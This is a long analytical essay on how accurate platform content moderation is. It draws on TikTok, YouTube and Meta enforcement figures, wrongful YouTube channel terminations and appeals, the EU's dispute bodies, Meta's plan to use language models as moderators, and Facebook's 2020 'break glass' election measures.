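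Reinstatements give a rough minimum for how often moderation is wrong. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 87% of them by software, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements were therefore 4.8% of removals, twice the error rate that TikTok's EU accuracy figure implies. The two figures cover different regions and kinds of content, so they don't contradict each other.

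Platforms must also send records of individual decisions to a public EU database. Each record gives the grounds for the decision, the kind of content and whether software was involved. A record might show that software removed a video under a rule against violence, but not whether the video was violent, so readers can't tell from the database how often platforms are right. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared the 353 million records that eight large platforms submitted in the database's first hundred days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found inconsistencies in a considerable share of the data, and X had the most.

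Companies also correct figures they have already published. Google reported that YouTube had reinstated 31,183 videos in the third quarter of 2023, then lowered the number to 26,483 because of bugs in its reporting system. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reviewed the outside audits that the DSA requires and found that results were improving but that moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult.

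### Disputed copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube publishes unusually detailed figures about copyright. Its Content ID system compares uploads with copyright owners' reference files and makes a claim when it finds a match. The owner can then block the video or collect its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that 4,454 owners used the system that year. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

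Claimants, rather than a neutral judge, decide these disputes. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, an uploader wins if the claimant withdraws the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. Some claimants may have lost valid claims by not replying, and others may have rejected good objections. The uploader can appeal a rejection, but the claimant may respond with a legal removal request, which can bring a copyright strike against the channel. Of the uploaders whose disputes failed in the second half of 2023, 94% did not appeal. Uploaders who appealed in 2025 won three times out of four, according to TorrentFreak.

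A low dispute rate is weak evidence that the 99.5% of claims that go undisputed are right. In 2021, the digital rights group EFF objected to this reading of YouTube's figures, arguing that users lack the time and money to press for improvements and have no comparable platform to move to.

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode and checking which ones it claimed. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. These rates depend on which videos the researchers chose to upload, so they don't mean that 45% of all claims are wrong.

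The researchers consider the matching technology advanced and blame most of the errors on YouTube's rules about who may use it. They attribute the wrongful claims to copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to. Large record labels used the system better than independent labels did, so it protected the large labels' music more effectively.

An honest mistake in a reference file can do similar damage. Google describes a news channel that submitted NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then claimed other channels' videos of the rover, including NASA's own. The software matched the footage correctly, so a better matching algorithm would have made the same claims. YouTube had to find and remove the reference file. Removing a file automatically releases every claim based on it.

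In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of the copyright claims that people made by hand, about twice the 0.54% rate for automated claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may handle harder cases.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home, so the company had to choose between missing more violations and removing more videos that broke no rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), one option was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check. YouTube instead let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some removals would be mistakes. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

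YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million for the previous quarter, while Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million. YouTube said removals more than doubled, which fits the lower number. Removals for suspected extremism or danger to children more than tripled, and the removed videos included harmless dares and challenges.

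Appeals against YouTube's video removals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so YouTube reinstated about four times as many videos. Because it had removed only about twice as many, reinstatements per removal roughly doubled.

The true number of mistakes was probably much higher than the number of reinstatements. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and YouTube reversed at most 1.5% of all removals. Many uploaders had little reason to appeal. Nobody had watched 42% of the removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and YouTube mostly withheld strikes when no person had reviewed the video. YouTube's reviewers normally clear millions of videos each quarter that its software has flagged. Without that check, YouTube would have removed at least some such videos.

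YouTube predicted the direction of the change and moved extra staff to appeals in advance. It knew much less about how many bad videos the broader removals had kept from viewers. It could have estimated this from the Violative View Rate, but that measure also depends on human reviewers. From mid-March to mid-April, YouTube had too few reviewers to judge the whole sample, and it warns that part of the data may be unrepresentative.

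### Meta's attempt to make fewer mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had been removing too much content, and that it thought one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened some rules and narrowed its automated enforcement to focus on severe violations and illegal activity.

Meta claimed to have halved its moderation mistakes by the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at more than 75%.

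A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment does not improve, as Social Media Today pointed out. Meta's removals fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If a company cuts its removals from 1,000 to 500 and its mistakes fall from 150 to 75, it makes half as many mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong.

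Precision, the share of removals that are correct, accounts for changes in how much is removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) first reported it, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was wrong on Facebook, and up to one in eight on Instagram. That is hardly better than the January estimate, so removing less probably accounts for much of the early fall in mistakes. However, Meta may not have measured the two figures in the same way.

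Many mistakes remain. The aggregator Particle News reports that Meta counted at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta says it wrongly removed fewer than one in every thousand items posted. These statements can both be true because users post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter.

Violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed the rise partly to its efforts to make fewer moderation mistakes and partly to users sharing more violent material. Bullying and harassment also increased, while most other categories of harmful content changed little. A stable figure is less reassuring where Meta had loosened a rule, because posts that the new rule allows no longer count as violations.

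The later figures are harder to interpret. By the third quarter of 2025, violent content had reached 0.19% to 0.20% of Facebook views, about three times its level a year earlier. Meta attributed that quarter's rise largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. Outsiders can't separate this effect from a real increase. Meta also had no comparison group, because the policy applied across its platforms, and conditions outside them were changing at the same time.

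In the fourth quarter, Meta adjusted its automated detection, and violent content on Facebook fell to 0.15–0.16%. Its error rate stayed about the same, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled false positives. By mid-2026, precision on Instagram was several points higher than in autumn 2025, and Meta described the amount of harmful content as broadly stable. Changing the detection threshold alone would normally have worsened either precision or the amount of harmful content, so by Meta's account its systems had become better at distinguishing posts that break its rules from posts that don't.

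### Language models as moderators

Meta expects large language models to improve its moderation further. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can take the written rule as an instruction and process a post together with the conversation around it. This could reduce mistakes on irony and news footage, and let engineers change a rule without collecting thousands of new examples.

Late in 2025, Meta reported a test in which the latest language models detected impersonations of celebrities better than its existing software and human reviewers did. Meta gave no error rates and did not say how large the test was. Impersonation is also relatively easy to check, because there is a real account to compare the suspected fake with. No such comparison is available for a joke about a politician, so the test doesn't show that the models can moderate jokes well.

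A more accurate model still faces the base-rate problem. Suppose a language model wrongly flags only 0.1% of the posts that follow the rules, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example, and still catches 90% of those that break them. If 10,000 of 10 million posts break the rules, the model correctly flags 9,000 posts and wrongly flags 9,990, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

Meta had begun deploying these models by March 2026 and plans to replace much of its current moderation with them over several years, leaving the most sensitive and difficult decisions to people. It also announced that it would use AI to help estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms. If similar models did both jobs, they could make the same mistakes. A model that classified every kitchen knife as a weapon would remove the cook's video, and a similar model checking a sample of removals would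 count the removal as correct. Meta could detect such errors by having people independently judge a random sample of posts, including posts on which the two models agree.

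## Wrongful channel and account terminations, and whether appeals correct them

An uploader whose video is wrongly removed from YouTube can keep publishing, but a wrongful channel termination deletes everything the owner has uploaded, often over many years, along with the list of subscribers. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, the owner can no longer download the videos or earn money from them, and YouTube may withhold unpaid earnings.

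YouTube removes most videos by terminating the channels that posted them. In one quarter, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos individually and another 54.2 million by terminating 4.8 million channels. That is an average of about 11 videos per channel, so channels with thousands of videos must be a small minority of those terminated.

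### How one ban spreads to other accounts

YouTube bans the person as well as the channel, because a spammer could otherwise open a new channel minutes after losing the old one. Someone whose channel YouTube has terminated may not use, own or create another channel. The ban covers channels they already have, channels they acquire later, and channels in which they appear repeatedly or prominently. YouTube calls breaking this ban circumvention and can terminate all of those channels in response. According to a YouTube report on disinfocode.eu, people who use a second channel to get around a restriction on their first can also lose all their channels.

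To enforce the ban, YouTube has to work out who is behind each channel. PPC Land reports that YouTube uses both software and people to find related channels, but YouTube's help page does not specify how much evidence it needs. A shared computer or a former assistant's login could wrongly suggest that two channels have the same owner.

Suppose YouTube terminates channel A after three copyright strikes, then wrongly concludes that A's owner also runs channel B and terminates B, which has no strikes. B's owner now counts as banned, so YouTube can also terminate that owner's second channel, C, and channel D, a friend's podcast that B's owner co-hosts every week, even though C and D also broke no rules. The friend is then banned too, and any other channel the friend owns is at risk.

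Even a very reliable method will produce some false links because it compares so many pairs of channels. With 5 million terminated channels and 100 million active ones (invented figures), there are 500 trillion pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being falsely linked, the method would still produce about 500 false links. Requiring stronger evidence has the same drawback as raising a classifier's threshold, because more real evaders would escape.

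Even when a platform correctly links accounts to the same owner, an earlier mistake or unresolved dispute involving one account can lead it to close another. Insider Gaming reports that the streamer Ironmouse lost her archive channel after a series of copyright strikes, and then her main channel because she owned both. She had not contested the strikes because she would have had to give the claimant her personal information. In another case, YouTube closed a channel with more than 100,000 subscribers over a comment its owner had written from a different account at age 13. It later apologised and called the ban a mistake.

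When YouTube removes a faulty Content ID reference file, all the copyright claims based on it lapse, but YouTube's help page describes no similar step for channels closed for being linked to another channel. Each owner has to appeal separately, and may have to prove that they have no connection to a channel they have never heard of.

### The YouTube dispute of November 2025

On 3 November 2025, Enderman, a technology YouTuber with more than 350,000 subscribers, said goodbye to the channel he had run for nine years. According to Sportskeeda's *Why was Enderman’s YouTube channel removed?*, YouTube had linked his channel to a Japanese one it had terminated for three copyright strikes. Enderman said the link was false. Another creator, Scrachit Gaming, reported the same problem and named other affected channels. Several false links to the same channel would suggest a common cause.

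Sportskeeda's *YouTube falsely terminating creators' channels controversy* reproduces the notice Enderman received, which said only that his channel "wasn't following our policy on Terms of Service" and did not mention the Japanese channel. His posts about it spread widely, and YouTube later restored his channel.

By then, many other creators were complaining that YouTube had closed their channels without warning and rejected their appeals within minutes. They blamed automation. YouTube denied that software had made the initial decisions, and its support team wrote on 8 November that people reviewed appeals. On 13 November, the company announced that staff had checked hundreds of social media complaints and the channels concerned, and had found no bugs. They had upheld the vast majority of the terminations and overturned "only a handful of nuanced cases", according to *YouTube responds to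 mass channel bans and moderation concerns*. YouTube said that many of the channels it refused to restore had uploaded low-value or copied videos in bulk.

The restored channels prove that YouTube made mistakes, but not that software made them, because a person can also link two channels wrongly. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that some creators inspected the metadata of YouTube's support messages and found that the messages had passed through Sprinklr, a customer service tool. The metadata doesn't show who decided the appeals. Another creator claimed that YouTube had wrongly terminated millions of channels, but neither the restored channels nor the metadata could establish that.

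YouTube's evidence was also limited, because its own staff did the checking and it did not publish the number of cases or let outsiders examine them. Even if there were no bugs, the decisions could still have been wrong. YouTube also said that it uses both automation and people to detect and terminate related channels. This is compatible with its denial only if people made the decisions in the disputed cases, which nobody outside the company could check.

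Less than a month later, YouTube made a similar mistake. Someone had copied a clip by SplashPlate, who makes Pokémon videos, and uploaded it to another channel with his watermark still on it. YouTube terminated that channel. Gamepressure reports that YouTube then apparently mistook SplashPlate for that channel's owner, reuploading a banned video. It terminated his channel for circumvention on 9 December and told him that the decision was final. YouTube restored the channel the next day, after the case had attracted wide attention, and acknowledged that he had broken no rule. YouTube seems to have treated the matching footage as evidence against him, when the watermark should have counted as evidence that the clip was his.

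### The 12 million terminations of 2025

The animator Nani Josh, who had lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers in November, asked on X whether 12 million creators could all have broken the rules. *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025* (Glaze, 2025) reports that YouTube confirmed the number but pointed out that one scammer can own hundreds of channels. The company attributed the latest quarter's terminations to a financial scam run from Southeast Asia.

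The 12 million covers only the first nine months of the year. Clownfish TV gives the quarterly figures from Google's report:

| Quarter | Channels terminated |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 2,897,659 |
| April to June 2025 | 2,105,778 |
| July to September 2025 | 7,456,811 |
| Total | 12,460,248 |

In the last three months of 2023, YouTube had terminated 20.5 million channels, so the 2025 figures were not a record.

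YouTube classed 6,914,112 of the channels it terminated between July and September 2025, or 93%, as spam, deceptive practices or scams. Total terminations rose by 5.4 million from the previous quarter, when there were 2.1 million. Even if all of those earlier terminations were for spam, spam would still account for at least 4.8 million of the increase. This fits YouTube's explanation, though it does not show where the spam came from.

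The total is slightly uncertain because Google changed its counting method in April 2025. Since then, it has counted each channel once, even if the channel broke several rules. It also moved some terminations from misinformation to spam, which raised spam's share a little. In the earlier quarter with 4.8 million terminations, spam made up 87%. Adding every misinformation case would have raised that to only 90%, so the change of category alone does not explain the 93%.

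These figures can't be used to answer Nani Josh's question, because YouTube itself decided which terminations to count as spam. It counted his channel as spam, while he insisted that all of his videos were original. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand, YouTube would have wrongly closed about 6,900 channels for spam that quarter. Creators would have dozens of new examples to cite every day, but the errors would not visibly change the totals.

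### A channel closed over a horror game

In October 2026, a French streamer known as j0nathan was trying to recover a channel with about 190,000 subscribers and more than 3,000 videos. YouTube had closed it over footage he uploaded of *Clive Barker's Hellraiser: Revival*, a horror game that opens with an explicit sex scene. According to Multiplayer.it's *YouTube chiude il canale di uno youtuber per un video di Hellraiser*, he told IGN that he had covered the nudity with black boxes and marked the video as not made for children. He had not restricted it to adults, because he thought the boxes were enough.

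YouTube removed the video and soon afterwards terminated the channel for "severe or repeated violations" of its rules on sex and nudity. The channel's owner said he had no earlier warnings or strikes. YouTube rejected his appeal within minutes. He also complained that other channels still showed the same scene uncensored. He was afraid to use his second channel in case YouTube treated this as circumvention and closed it too.

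PlayGround.ru's *YouTube восстановил канал стримера, удаленного из-за демонстрации геймплея Clive Barker's Hellraiser* (2026) reports that a streamer whose channel was removed for showing gameplay from the Hellraiser game announced its return on 13 October, after IGN and other outlets covered the case. YouTube confirmed that he had not broken its rules and also restored the disputed video, but he planned to delete it anyway to be safe.

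Most of this account comes from j0nathan. Attack of the Fanboy notes that the game's developer had advised streamers to use age restrictions, so YouTube had some reason to look closely at the video. But an age restriction would have dealt with that problem without deleting 3,000 other videos. If YouTube's final decision was right, both the termination and the rejection of his appeal were wrong.

Later that month, YouTube began testing a less drastic procedure for some channels that it would otherwise terminate for spam. According to *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026), YouTube locks such a channel for 30 days, during which the owner cannot upload videos or post comments. The owner can edit or delete the offending videos and ask YouTube to review the channel, or delete every video, which unlocks the channel immediately and preserves its subscribers, name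 and eligibility to earn money. If the owner does nothing, YouTube terminates the channel after 30 days.

Owners can still appeal during the trial. If their clean-up fails the review, they can still delete everything before the deadline (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*). The procedure gives owners time to act before YouTube deletes their work, but it is less useful to someone who has done nothing wrong, because they have to guess which videos YouTube objects to. The trial would not have helped j0nathan, whose case concerned nudity, or Enderman, whose own videos were not the problem.

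### Suspended groups and accounts at Meta

In June 2025, administrators of Facebook groups about subjects such as parenting, pets and bargain hunting reported that Meta had suspended their groups for supposed nudity or terrorism. Suspending a group cuts off all its members, including those who never posted anything objectionable. Meta told TechCrunch that a technical error had affected some groups and that it was fixing the problem. It did not accept that there was a wider problem with individual accounts, although many Facebook and Instagram users were also complaining of wrongful bans.

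In response to similar complaints, YouTube found no fault in its systems and treated the mistakes as isolated cases, whereas Meta admitted a fault that affected many groups at once. If a single error has suspended a thousand groups, engineers can find and restore them together. Correcting the error through appeals would require every administrator to complain and reviewers to decide each case correctly. TechCrunch reported that some administrators were advising others to wait for the fix instead of appealing.

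Some users did not get their accounts back through Meta's own procedures. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline in May 2026, Meta repeatedly refused to comment on users' problems but frequently overturned bans when the BBC raised individual cases. These reversals show that Meta could recognise a mistake when somebody with influence asked it to look again, but not how many bans were wrong, because the BBC presumably chose the most convincing cases.

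### What happens in an appeal

YouTube gives the owner of a terminated channel one year to appeal but considers only one appeal, so the owner cannot later submit important evidence left out of it. Further appeals receive an automatic email that refers to the original rejection.

A channel owner who gets only one appeal needs to know what the accusation is to use it well. 404 Media's *YouTube Bans Popular ASMR Artists, Accusing Them of Making 'Sexually Gratifying' Content* reports that YouTube closed the channels of a group of creators who whisper, tap or brush objects near a microphone to relax their listeners. YouTube emailed them that it had reviewed their content and found severe or repeated violations of its rules on sex and nudity. It then told reporters that it had closed the channels for linking to forbidden material elsewhere. A creator who relied on the email might have used her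 only appeal to defend her videos and never addressed the links.

The German civil rights organisation GFF made a similar objection in a complaint about YouTube under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), arguing that vague explanations often leave users unable to challenge decisions effectively. YouTube said in November 2025 that it was working on more specific explanations, including when in a video a violation occurs.

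The speed of appeals varies greatly. Nani Josh reported a rejection after five minutes, while another creator had been waiting since 1 October when YouTube's support team replied on 8 November. Five minutes is too short to watch much of an animator's catalogue, though a reviewer may need only a minute to recognise a channel that posts the same scam repeatedly.

YouTube answers repeat appeals automatically, which explains some of the instant replies but cannot explain an instant rejection of a first appeal. Reports that separated first appeals from later ones would therefore be much better evidence than screenshots that show only a quick reply.

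YouTube's statements about human review also leave unclear how much people decide. For single videos, Google's *Appeals* promises a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. For channels, YouTube has said that people review appeals, but according to PiunikaWeb it has also acknowledged that AI helps to process them. Both statements would be true if software recommended a decision and a person approved it within seconds. Human review would then be a weak safeguard, as it is when a moderator confirms whatever a classifier flags. Records of how long reviewers spent on each appeal, and how often they disagreed with the software, would show whether the review was genuine.

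Complaining in public sometimes works better than appealing. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* lists a film channel and a true-crime channel that YouTube restored after their owners posted about them on X. This also happened before the 2025 dispute. YouTube closed the comedian Grant Lyon's board game channel for spam in December 2023. It reinstated the channel in early January after a public campaign, with an email that Lyon summarised as "Our mistake", according to BoardGameWire's *It’s frustrating all that work can be wiped away*.

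These cases make publicity look somewhat more important than it is, because channels restored after an ordinary appeal don't make the news and some of the publicised ones might have returned anyway. But YouTube had already told SplashPlate that his termination was final and had rejected j0nathan's appeal. YouTube also confirmed that its November 2025 review started from social media posts and took place outside its usual procedures. Owners who had posted about their channels could therefore get a further review that the one-appeal rule denied to everyone else. A creator with 200 subscribers is much less likely to attract enough attention to get one.

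### Why reversals do not give an error rate

YouTube publishes how many removed videos it reinstates on appeal, but Creator Handbook noted that the company gave no such figure for terminated channels when it answered its critics in 2025. In the quarter when the company removed 9.5 million individual videos, uploaders appealed 482,453 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos, or 15% of those appealed and 0.8% of those removed. Neither percentage covers the 54.2 million videos removed when YouTube terminated their channels.

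Even a published reinstatement rate for channels would be hard to interpret. In an invented example, a platform terminates 1,000 channels, 100 of them wrongly. The owners of 60 wrongly terminated channels appeal, and so do the owners of 100 channels that broke the rules. If reviewers spot half of the mistakes and never restore a channel that broke the rules, they reinstate 30 of the 160 channels, or 19%. If they spot only a tenth of the mistakes, they reinstate 6, or 4%. The true error rate is 10% in both cases, but the platform with the worse reviews looks more accurate. YouTube's statement that it upheld the vast majority of terminations could therefore reflect either good decisions or poor reviews.

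Lists kept by creators are incomplete in different ways. One list recorded 260 closures and 37 reversals, or 14%. The other 223 channels may include some that broke the rules, some that YouTube closed wrongly and never restored, and some whose owners were still waiting for a decision. If every reversal was justified, the share of wrongful closures on the list could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. The list also includes only channels its compiler heard about, and scammers with hundreds of disposable channels have little reason to report losing them. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of the 12 million terminations were wrong.

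Reversal rates for internal complaints in the EU have the same limits and also depend on what each company counts as a complaint. Maynard compiled the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and calculated that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. He left out another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search because Google did not report their outcomes, and he warns that counts from different services are not comparable.

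A company could estimate the error rate for terminations by checking a random sample, as Google does for Maps. But it would need to sample large channels separately, because a random sample of the 12 million terminated channels would be almost entirely small spam channels. For example, if 12,000 of them (an invented number) had more than 100,000 subscribers, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

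### The EU's independent dispute bodies

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. These bodies can rule that a platform was wrong, but their decisions are not binding.

In its first report, which covers November 2024 to August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe counted nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 were within its remit. It decided over 1,500 of them, and more than three-quarters of the decisions went against the platform. Most of those favoured restoring a post or an account.

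That rate includes cases the centre decided without examining the content, so it isn't the share of platform decisions the centre found to be wrong. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the centre ruled for the user by default when a platform failed to send it the content. Suppose 600 (an invented number) of 1,500 decisions were default rulings, and 1,125 of the 1,500, or 75%, went against the platform. The centre would then have disagreed with the platform in 525 of the 900 cases it could examine, or 58%.

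The centre depends heavily on platforms' cooperation. It received no content from YouTube in that period and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. YouTube objected that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, The Sun Malaysia reports. The lack of content especially affected disputes over terminations, because the centre can look at a post that is still online but can hardly judge a deleted channel unless the platform supplies the videos.

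Other figures on these bodies also combine different kinds of cases. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users choose which disputes to bring, so the 52% is not the platforms' overall error rate. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platforms in 70% of about 1,400 cases of alleged hate speech. The platforms had left those posts online, so the 70% is evidence of too little removal, not of wrongful terminations.

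A favourable ruling does not necessarily restore an account. RTÉ reports that the centre still does not receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. The owner of Chase Car, a YouTube channel about electric cars, said that YouTube's software stopped the channel from earning money, a human reviewer cleared it, and months later YouTube terminated it for spam. A certified dispute body found that the termination was not rightful, but according to the owner, YouTube had not acted on the ruling by December 2025.

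## Whether companies are unable or unwilling to do better

When a wrongly terminated channel stays closed or a feed keeps spreading a rumour, the company may be unable to do better or may have decided not to pay for it. Many critics believe the latter. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that Ava Lee, who directs the campaign group People vs Big Tech, called TikTok's addictive design a business model and not an accident. On this view, companies know which changes would help but reject them because the changes would make people use the platform less.

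Good evidence of unwillingness would be a company that dropped an effective measure because it hurt the business. Dropping a measure because it penalised users who had broken no rule, however, may be reasonable. Evidence of inability would be a company that accepted a real loss and still did not get the result it wanted. Most known cases of both kinds come from Facebook, because so many of its internal documents have leaked.

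### Facebook's "bad for the world" classifier

In November 2020, Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" on the company's internal network. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described them that month in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, although the Knight First Amendment Institute essay dates the work to early 2021.

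The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team then trained a classifier to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts in the feed.

The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each opening a session, and its executives watch the number closely. The team wrote in its summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the weaker version.

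An example with invented numbers shows what the company gave up. Suppose each post would normally get 1,000 views. Cutting the views of the worst 100 posts by 80% would prevent 80,000 views, while cutting the views of the worst 300 by 20% would prevent 60,000. The second, weaker version still helps, but it leaves the posts that most attract people near the top, and that may be why people kept opening the app.

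This case comes close to meeting the test, because Facebook tried a measure, found that it worked and weakened it to avoid a drop in use. But the size of that drop is not public, and it might have been temporary, like the early gain from Facebook's extra notifications. Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its impact on time spent.

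Roose and colleagues also describe two tools that Facebook blocked or restricted. One would have told users that they had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. The other demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments without breaking the hate speech rules themselves. According to people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed the first and limited the second to Facebook groups because both would have mainly affected right-wing users or publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the company's work against harmful content, disputed this. He said that the first tool had worked less well than hoped, and that people could abuse the second by filling an opponent's page with toxic comments. It is therefore disputed whether Facebook held the tools back for political reasons or because they had defects.

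### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook also prepared a set of emergency changes for the 2020 US presidential election, which its staff called "break glass" measures. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the January 6th Select Committee's *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023). This is a leaked staff draft from the congressional committee that investigated the attack of 6 January 2021, and the committee never adopted it. The draft counts 63 measures and gives dates for twelve of them, including these five:

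| Measure | On | Off | On again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts in proportion to the estimated chance that they contain hate speech or incitement | 20–29 October | 3 December | After 6 January, until 25 January |
| Demote posts that match claims of voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6–30 January, for other false claims |
| Demote users who repeatedly post debunked claims | 5 November | 3 December | 14–29 January |
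| Demote low-quality news and boost high-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January to 16 February |
| Keep groups under 21 days old out of recommendations | 4 October | Stayed on | |

Under the first measure, a post with a 5% chance of breaking the rules lost 5% of its ranking score. If the classifier gave the cook's knife video a 40% chance, its score would fall from 0.10 to 0.06. Jackson (2024), a co-author of the staff draft, writes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that internal messages suggest this was highly effective, but that Facebook could reach most of the harmful posts only by acting on low-confidence estimates. Of 100 posts with a 5% chance, about 95 would have broken no rule but would still lose some reach. Executives were reluctant to accept this at first, though their reluctance may have had nothing to do with profit, because the measure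 also harmed innocent users.

The news measure relied on a secret score that Facebook gives publishers for the quality of their journalism. The score normally has little influence on the feed, but Mark Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight several days after the election. According to employees, posts by CNN, the New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while posts by strongly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. At a staff meeting, some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay.

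Outside researchers found evidence that the feed changed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used data from Meta to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the emergency measures. A surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the effect.

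In these data, the shift towards trustworthy news lasted from 3 November until 8 March, but the staff draft shows that Facebook switched off its news measure for five weeks in the middle, so that measure is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Other measures may have contributed, or people may have turned to established news outlets for reasons unrelated to the feed.

The measures did not stop the campaign to overturn the election result. Former committee staff wrote in Just Security that many of the measures worked before the election, but that conspiracy theories about the result then spread through Facebook groups. The first "Stop the Steal" group gained 361,292 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it, and many similar groups followed. Facebook had no rule against denying an election result, so its staff could not act against a group until it had broken enough other rules.

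Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team behind the measures, suggested a working group to study the problem. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying it would "just create momentum and expectation for action". The staff draft concludes that Facebook did "not even try" to deal with election denial. Because Facebook chose not to study the problem, it is hard to tell what the company could have achieved against it.

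### Why Facebook withdrew the measures

*Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021), Facebook's own account, describes the measures as a response to specific warning signs, such as spikes in user-reported posts. The company turned some of them off gradually as those signs returned to normal, and kept many in place until the new president took office. Rosen had already said in November 2020 that Facebook never planned to make them permanent. The staff draft partly supports him, because it reports that Facebook's measurements of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December.

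But according to the draft, many of the measures slowed growth, which caused friction between Chakrabarti's team and the rest of the company. Jackson reports that Facebook ended some of the measures on groups after an internal study found that they reduced harm but greatly slowed the growth of groups. This is the clearest example of a company dropping an effective measure because it hurt the business. The evidence about motive is weaker for the news measure. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said that Facebook gave up the safeguards for the sake of growth, but Facebook had described the measure as temporary from the start.

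On 8 December, a Facebook employee noted that three of the emergency measures had been turned off too early because of an "execution error", including one that had frozen comments in groups with a lot of hateful and violent speech. The company chose to leave them off, reasoning that their absence was "not likely to be obvious" and that restoring them was not "worth the risk". After the attack on the Capitol, Facebook reinstated many of its emergency measures within days.

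### The dispute over research on Facebook's feed

The emergency measures overlapped with a large experiment on Facebook's feed. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and other academics working with Meta gave a randomly chosen group of users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. The ranked feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, the researchers concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of growing political polarisation.

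In a 2024 letter to the same journal, Bagchi and colleagues objected that the emergency measures had changed the ranked feed during the experiment, and that the paper did not report this. The result might therefore not apply to the feed Facebook normally shows.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the emergency measures reduced the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). That is still less than in the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and some of the measures lasted for only part of the experiment.

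Jackson reports that the researchers who ran the experiment stand by their results and had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it, though they do not claim that Facebook did so.

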